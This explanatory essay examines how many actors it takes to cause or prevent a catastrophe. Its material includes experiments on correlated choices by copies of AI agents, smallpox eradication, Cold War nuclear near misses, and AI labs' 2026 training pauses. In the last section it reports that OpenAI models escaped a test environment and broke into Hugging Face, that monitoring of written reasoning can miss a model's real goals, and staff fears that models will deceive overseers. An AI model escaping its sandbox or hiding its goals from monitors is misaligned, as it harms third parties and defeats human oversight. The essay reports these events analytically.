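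The models made a different mistake in the weakest-link game, where they often missed chances to save money by cutting effort that did not raise the group's minimum. Each unit of effort costs a player $2, and raising the minimum by one unit is worth $3 to every player. If one player has promised an effort of 5 and another only 2, the first can cut its effort to 2 and gain $6 without lowering the minimum. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) profiles models using a set of games that includes a similar one for ten agents, and reports that these profiles predict how well teams of agents do scientific work.

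### Why copies of one model are not independent

A language model's answer depends on its trained parameters, its input and some random sampling. Copies of a model given the same input share the first two, so only the sampling can make their answers differ. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found that sampling often doesn't make the answers differ enough.

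In the task, four copies of a model each decide whether to participate, without communicating, and the group does best if close to a third of them participate. Each prompt can include an identifier, a long random string of digits and letters unrelated to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the identifier as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Under this rule, a copy would participate if its identifier began with 2 but not if it began with c.

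With separate random identifiers, this rule works about as well as independent random choice. With one shared identifier, all four copies of Sol made the same choice in 91% of groups, and all four copies of Gemini did so in 88%. Independent choices would have matched in about 20% of groups. Each copy still participated about a third of the time, so a test of a single agent would not have revealed the problem. Separate identifiers can also fail if they begin with their creation time. These identifiers all counted as low numbers, so over 90% of the agents participated.

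The effect on safety depends on how many actors it takes to cause the harm. Suppose participating were a dangerous act, and four copies of Sol behaved as they did in this task. The last column is approximate, based on the 91% agreement and the participation rate of about one third.

| Dangerous choices needed, of four agents | Catastrophe if the agents choose independently | Catastrophe if copies share an identifier |
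|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | about 40% |
| 4 | 1.2% | about 30% |

As with other shared errors, agreement lowers the risk (here by half) when one agent can cause the catastrophe alone, but it removes most of the protection when all four must err. The volunteer's dilemma is like the second case, because the harm occurs only if nobody acts. With ten selfish actors and a cost of acting equal to a tenth of the benefit, each stands by 77% of the time in equilibrium. If they choose independently, nobody acts 7.7% of the time, but if they all follow the same random number, nobody acts 77% of the time.

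The advantage at k = 1 holds only while the copies receive similar inputs. If ten copies work on ten different problems, and each problem has an independent 1% chance of triggering a dangerous mistake, the risk is 9.6%, the same as for ten unrelated actors. Many copies of one model can therefore be dangerous in either game.

Telling the agents to choose at random helped, but not enough. Ezaki and colleagues instructed each agent to participate with probability one third, independently of the others. When the agents in a group shared an identifier, they still all made the same choice in 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's. Mixing models may not help much, since Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier more than 90% of the time. Giving each agent its own private random number worked much better, and in all 768 answers the agent participated exactly when its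 number was below one third.

### When somebody has to do something different

People seem to avoid this kind of agreement better than AI agents do, at least in one game that both have played. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), commuters repeatedly choose between two identical roads. The trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and up to 100 if they all take the same road. As in Chicken, each does best by choosing differently from the others.

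Fifty copies of a GPT model had an average travel time of 64 minutes when a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before. After the researchers added a warning that others might follow the same tip, about 96% of the agents ended up on one road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did, even after 100 rounds. Groups of twenty people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split, while groups of twenty GPT agents crowded onto one road. Claude and Gemini agents also became less willing to follow the tip, but they didn't get stuck on one road.

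People who shared the roads with agents learned to take the road the agents avoided. With fifteen agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. A few actors who behave differently can therefore reduce the harm from many identical ones. In a volunteer's dilemma, however, those few would bear the burden of the rescue.

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), people and AI agents tried a different task, in which group members repeatedly made guesses and learned only how the group as a whole had done. Both did worse in larger groups, but the decline was often steeper for the agents. Some people, but no AI agents, kept the same guess for a whole game. More people did this in larger groups, which left fewer players who had to adjust to each other and may help explain how people coordinate.

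Agents may therefore need someone to assign their roles. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents avoided costly tasks when resources were scarce and duplicated each other's work when their instructions were ambiguous. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) tests whether teams of agents let a harm happen that each member would have stopped if working alone, and concludes that putting one agent in charge of the outcome can prevent this.

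## Real cases: eradication, nuclear alarms, lone initiatives and AI pauses

In a laboratory game, researchers decide how many players it takes to cause or prevent a loss, and they can repeat it with other people. Real cases happen once, and historians may still disagree decades later about who could have caused or prevented the harm.

### Smallpox

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the disease can spread back to other countries from any country where it still circulates. When the World Health Organization (WHO) started its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year. Rich countries had already eliminated it at home, but eradication required every poor country to do the same.

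Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, asks whether the last country with a disease would want to eliminate it. If it would, each government only needs to be confident that the others will do their part. If it wouldn't, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma and somebody has to enforce it, which the WHO has no power to do. Smallpox looked like the first, easier case. Barrett estimates that India gained about $150 million a year from eradication, mostly because fewer people fell ill, while eliminating the disease cost India only about $17 million extra.

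Rich countries gained from smallpox eradication because they could stop vaccinating. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, the United States had no smallpox in 1968 but spent $92.8 million on 14.2 million vaccinations, and nine people died of complications. Cutting cases worldwide by 99% would have saved little of this money, because a traveller could still have brought the virus back. The benefit came only once the last case was gone, but then every country received it. By contrast, Barrett notes that a rich country that has eliminated measles gains nothing directly by paying for control elsewhere, so any such payment is aid.

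Many poor countries, including India, had tried to eliminate smallpox and failed because they lacked the technical and managerial skills. They needed outside help, which left the rich countries with something like a volunteer's dilemma. The international part of the campaign cost about $100 million. Barrett values the savings to the United States alone at about $5 billion, roughly fifty times that cost, so the country would have gained even if it had paid the $100 million by itself.

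The campaign was nevertheless always short of money. Its first budget, $2.4 million for 1967, came to about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme. The United States gave more than anyone else but didn't fill the gap, and other countries, especially Sweden, had to step in. Barrett suggests that the United States hoped others would pay and thought it fair that they should. He adds that no group of Americans gained enough from eradication to lobby hard for it. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) concludes that the campaign very nearly failed, even though, in theory, free riding shouldn't have been a problem.

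The countries that still had smallpox paid about $200 million themselves. Most of them spent little more than they were already spending on control, according to the campaign's director, D. A. Henderson, quoted in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019). Donors, mainly the Soviet Union and the United States, also gave 407 million doses of vaccine. Campaigners appealed to the donors' self-interest, telling the United States that it could free twenty countries in West and Central Africa of smallpox for $15 million, the amount it spent in 39 days on keeping the disease out. A similar argument persuaded Sweden to pay for work in India.

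By September 1973 only Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia still had smallpox. Health workers there concentrated on finding cases and vaccinating the people around them, which was easier for a weak health service than vaccinating everybody. Ethiopia was the most reluctant because, as *Towards the endgame and beyond* explains, famine was a much bigger problem there than the mild form of smallpox in circulation. The government agreed to a programme only after an Austrian doctor close to the emperor intervened. Teams with helicopters stopped the disease in Ethiopia by the end of 1976, during a civil war, but refugees had carried it into Somalia, where the last case outside a laboratory occurred in October 1977.

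Ethiopia's reluctance suggests that smallpox eradication was closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the average gains imply. Persuasion and foreign money took the place of enforcement between governments, but vaccinators used force on some villagers. Stanley Music, an epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh, recalled that vaccinators chased people who ran away and broke down locked doors.

Good incentives don't guarantee success either. Barrett calculated in 2004 that the United States would gain from paying to eradicate polio too, provided countries could stop vaccinating afterwards. The campaign expected to reach zero cases around 2005, but polio was still paralysing children twenty years later.

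Eradication also created a danger that any one actor could cause. As countries stopped vaccinating, fewer people were immune, so a single release of the virus could do more harm. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after working in a building where a laboratory kept the virus.

### A submarine near Cuba

Eradicating smallpox required many governments to act, but the best-known nuclear near misses depended on a few people holding back. On October 1, 1962, four Soviet submarines left for Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States didn't know about the torpedoes. On October 27, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers tracked one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small practice depth charges to signal it to surface. B-59 surfaced that evening with its batteries exhausted.

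American logs and cables document this much. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation that publishes declassified records, Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the Soviet captains later said they never received the message.

What happened on board is less certain. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a report the submarine commanders drafted that December mentions no incident on B-59, and the commanders tried to suppress the story for almost forty years. The evidence that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, called for the nuclear torpedo comes from later recollections. The best-known account is in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, and Ryurik Ketov gave another in a 2012 interview. In both accounts, Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped calm the captain or change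 his mind.

| | Orlov's account | Ketov's account |
|---|---|---|
| Where the narrator was | On B-59, as an intelligence officer | In command of another submarine |
| When Savitsky called for the torpedo | Under water, after hours of explosions | On the surface, when he thought the Americans were attacking |
| What stopped him | He calmed down and consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Maslennikov | A blocked stairway delayed him, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling |

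Both accounts may be true. Peace News, summarising Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, reports that two other officers from B-59 also remembered an order given under water, and that one of them described a second order given on the surface. But Burr and Blanton write in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given such an order. In his only public talk about that night, in 1997, Arkhipov didn't mention his own part in stopping a launch.

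Whether Arkhipov was decisive depends on who had to agree to a launch. In the usual story, all three senior officers on board (Savitsky, Maslennikov and Arkhipov) had to consent, though National Geographic's *You and almost everyone you know owe your life to this man* (2016) calls the exact details controversial. Under that rule, any of the three could have prevented a launch, and Arkhipov was decisive only if the other two both wanted one. Orlov doesn't report what Maslennikov advised.

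Other evidence suggests different rules. The captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed their submarine. On B-130, another of the four submarines, a security officer told the captain that he couldn't arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. If Savitsky could have fired on his own authority, Arkhipov had influence but no veto. In Ketov's version, the blocked stairway and the American signal also helped to prevent a launch. Arkhipov probably helped too, but the evidence doesn't show that he prevented it alone. A launch by itself would not have led to a wider nuclear war, although Burr and Blanton think the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons.

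Requiring three officers to agree is a strong protection only if they judge separately. If each had an independent 10% chance of agreeing to a launch, the risk would be 0.1% for one submarine and 0.4% for four. But the officers on B-59 all endured heat of 45 to 50°C, bad air and a lack of contact with Moscow. If such conditions had a 5% chance of convincing all three officers on a submarine that war had begun, the risk for four submarines would be about 19%. Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident caused by exhausted men and failing machines.

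### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect several missiles launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite command centre, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no fault. But the visual images didn't confirm a launch, and Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles. He correctly reported a false alarm. An investigation later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

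Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers it extremely unlikely that Petrov's superiors would have started a nuclear war if he had acted differently. The popular claim that he prevented one assumes that they would have. The alarm appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, so Petrov couldn't have stopped it by staying silent. Three higher command centres could each assess it. Even if all of them had believed it, the country's leaders would first have had to issue a preliminary command, which would only have made a launch physically possible. Under standard procedure, they would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

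If Podvig is right, Petrov was one of several people who could have prevented a disaster, and he probably wasn't decisive. His report still helped, because a wrong assessment would have left one fewer safeguard. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that Russia's UN mission also denied in 2006 that any single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. But the mission had an obvious interest in making the Soviet system look safe.

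Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, took the opposite view. In an interview quoted on Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a page that defends Petrov's reputation, he described the Soviet Union of 1983 as nervous, prone to mistakes and on "hair-trigger alert". His point is that frightened leaders might not have followed the procedure. Podvig concedes that the system technically allowed a launch based only on a warning, and that the Soviet record consists mostly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. But he has found no evidence that anyone at the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. Although Podvig's account doesn't rule out the risk of a launch, it is more convincing because it explains what each person could do, whereas Blair describes the mood of the country.

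### When more protection makes people less safe

Podvig thinks the Soviet warning system's poor reputation helped operators recognise false alarms. Better equipment would have raised fewer false alarms, but operators might have been more likely to believe them. This is one way adding protection can backfire, as Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's three hypotheses about why adding guards may reduce security. The first is common-mode error, in which an added guard or device can bring down the whole system. The second is social shirking, in which guards leave the work to each other, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The third is overcompensation, in which people take larger risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses.

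Common-mode errors have caused real disasters. Two bodyguards of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, killed her in 1984. In 1966, a metal plate added as a safety device came loose in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, blocked coolant flow and caused a partial meltdown.

Extra guards can add more risk than they remove. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of attacking a nuclear site in a given year, and each guard has an independent 10% chance of failing to stop them. Each guard also has a 0.1% chance of helping thieves from inside. The yearly risk is 0.6% with one guard and 0.25% with two, but it rises to 0.3% with three and 1% with ten. The best number depends on how often outsiders attack and how trustworthy the guards are, and both are hard to measure. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to examine each added guard, but it doesn't show that existing sites have too many.

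### Acting without permission

Unlike most guards who help thieves, people who act on everyone's behalf may think they are doing good. In July 1997, New Zealand's agriculture ministry refused to allow the import of a virus to kill the rabbits that were ruining farmland. In August, officials found the virus spreading in the south of the country because somebody had brought it in illegally.

Anyone who could obtain the virus could impose it on the whole country, and nobody could recall it once it was spreading among wild rabbits. Under the unilateralist's curse, an official refusal will fail if even one person with access disagrees strongly enough. This was also partly a case of free driving, since farmers had more to gain from dead rabbits than most New Zealanders did. Within weeks the government gave up containing the virus and made it legal for farmers to spread it. That was reasonable given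 that the release couldn't be undone, but it also gave the lawbreakers what they wanted.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to allow such births until the procedure was better shown to be safe and society broadly agreed to it. Many laboratories had the necessary skills, so one willing team was enough to break the consensus.

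Other people could have prevented the experiment. Several scientists abroad knew what He planned, and some advised him against it, but none made his plans public in time. They may have faced a volunteer's dilemma, since whoever spoke out risked a dispute with a colleague while everyone would share the benefit. After the announcement, scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

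He Jiankui could be punished because he had announced what he had done. The threat of punishment may deter others, but his punishment came too late to protect the twins, who bear most of the risk. Both this experiment and the rabbit virus show that official refusals and professional norms can fail when one person can act alone. Neither case threatened humanity, so they don't show how often people would defy those refusals and norms if the possible harm were much greater.

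### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Companies that develop advanced AI can also act without the consent of the people they put at risk. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

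OpenAI's second reason for slowing down was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It used the time to isolate its research systems and expand its monitoring. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Doubt therefore leads to inaction, as it should have in the Soviet command centres, and inaction is the safer choice in both cases.

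The monitoring is not foolproof, because it relies partly on a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI also kept many of Astra's training and evaluation tasks paused until they met its stricter security requirements.

One company can prevent its own accidents but not its rivals'. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a total risk of 9.6%. If one of them pauses for two weeks, the total falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. If that company uses the pause to halve its own risk for the whole year, the total falls to 8.7%. If the other four adopt the same safeguards, it falls to 4.9%. Most of the possible benefit of a pause therefore depends on what others learn from it or copy. If instead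 all five would trigger the same disaster, as in the candle house, one company's pause doesn't prevent it when the others go ahead.

Rivals may copy a pause or take advantage of it. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suits a game of Chicken, in which rivals would take advantage. In a stag hunt, they would have a reason to copy the pause, as followers copied leaders in the weakest-link experiments. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic, another leading AI company, delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security, but doesn't connect the delay with OpenAI's decision. Outsiders know about OpenAI's pauses mainly from OpenAI, so a rival willing to hold back only if OpenAI did would have had little independent evidence to check.

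The pauses may not have required much self-sacrifice. A company whose models break into other companies' systems risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, so it has its own reasons to fix the problem. OpenAI says the security work caused great cost and delay, but a two-week pause and a postponed training run don't show whether it would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report, which cited more than two dozen people. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to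 IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Fewer people could then misuse a model, but the company could still cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, supports this. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Neither statement commits the company to a particular limit, so a rival can't rely on it. An individual employee has even less power to prevent a catastrophe, because a colleague can take over any work the employee refuses to do.

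### How cases enter the record

The employees who spoke to Axios may not be typical, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Similar selection affects all the cases here. People remember smallpox partly because the campaign succeeded, whereas earlier campaigns against hookworm, malaria, yellow fever and yaws failed. He Jiankui is famous because he went ahead, but nobody knows how many scientists could have done the same and quietly decided not to. Without that number, we can't tell from his case how likely any one of them was to act.

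Nuclear near misses with a hero also get more attention than those without one. In January 1978 a Soviet radar station ran a computer in training mode without telling its superiors, which set off an alarm showing a missile attack from China. A command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The incident is little known, perhaps because no single person got the credit. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known, but the B-59 story stayed secret for decades, and there may be others that still are.

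Survival is also weak evidence that the risk was low. If the world went through ten crises, each with a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, it had a 90% chance of getting through all ten. If the risk was 10% per crisis, it still had a 35% chance. Survival therefore favours the lower estimate by less than three to one. The evidence is weaker still if a war would have left nobody to study the crises, because any historian would then find a record without a war, however high the risk had been.

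Nobody can rerun these events without Arkhipov, Petrov or Sweden's money to see what would have happened. A case is more informative when it includes everyone who faced the same choice. Podvig describes such a case from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres a false order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake. The other put its missile unit on alert, but that couldn't start a war because a launch required further orders.
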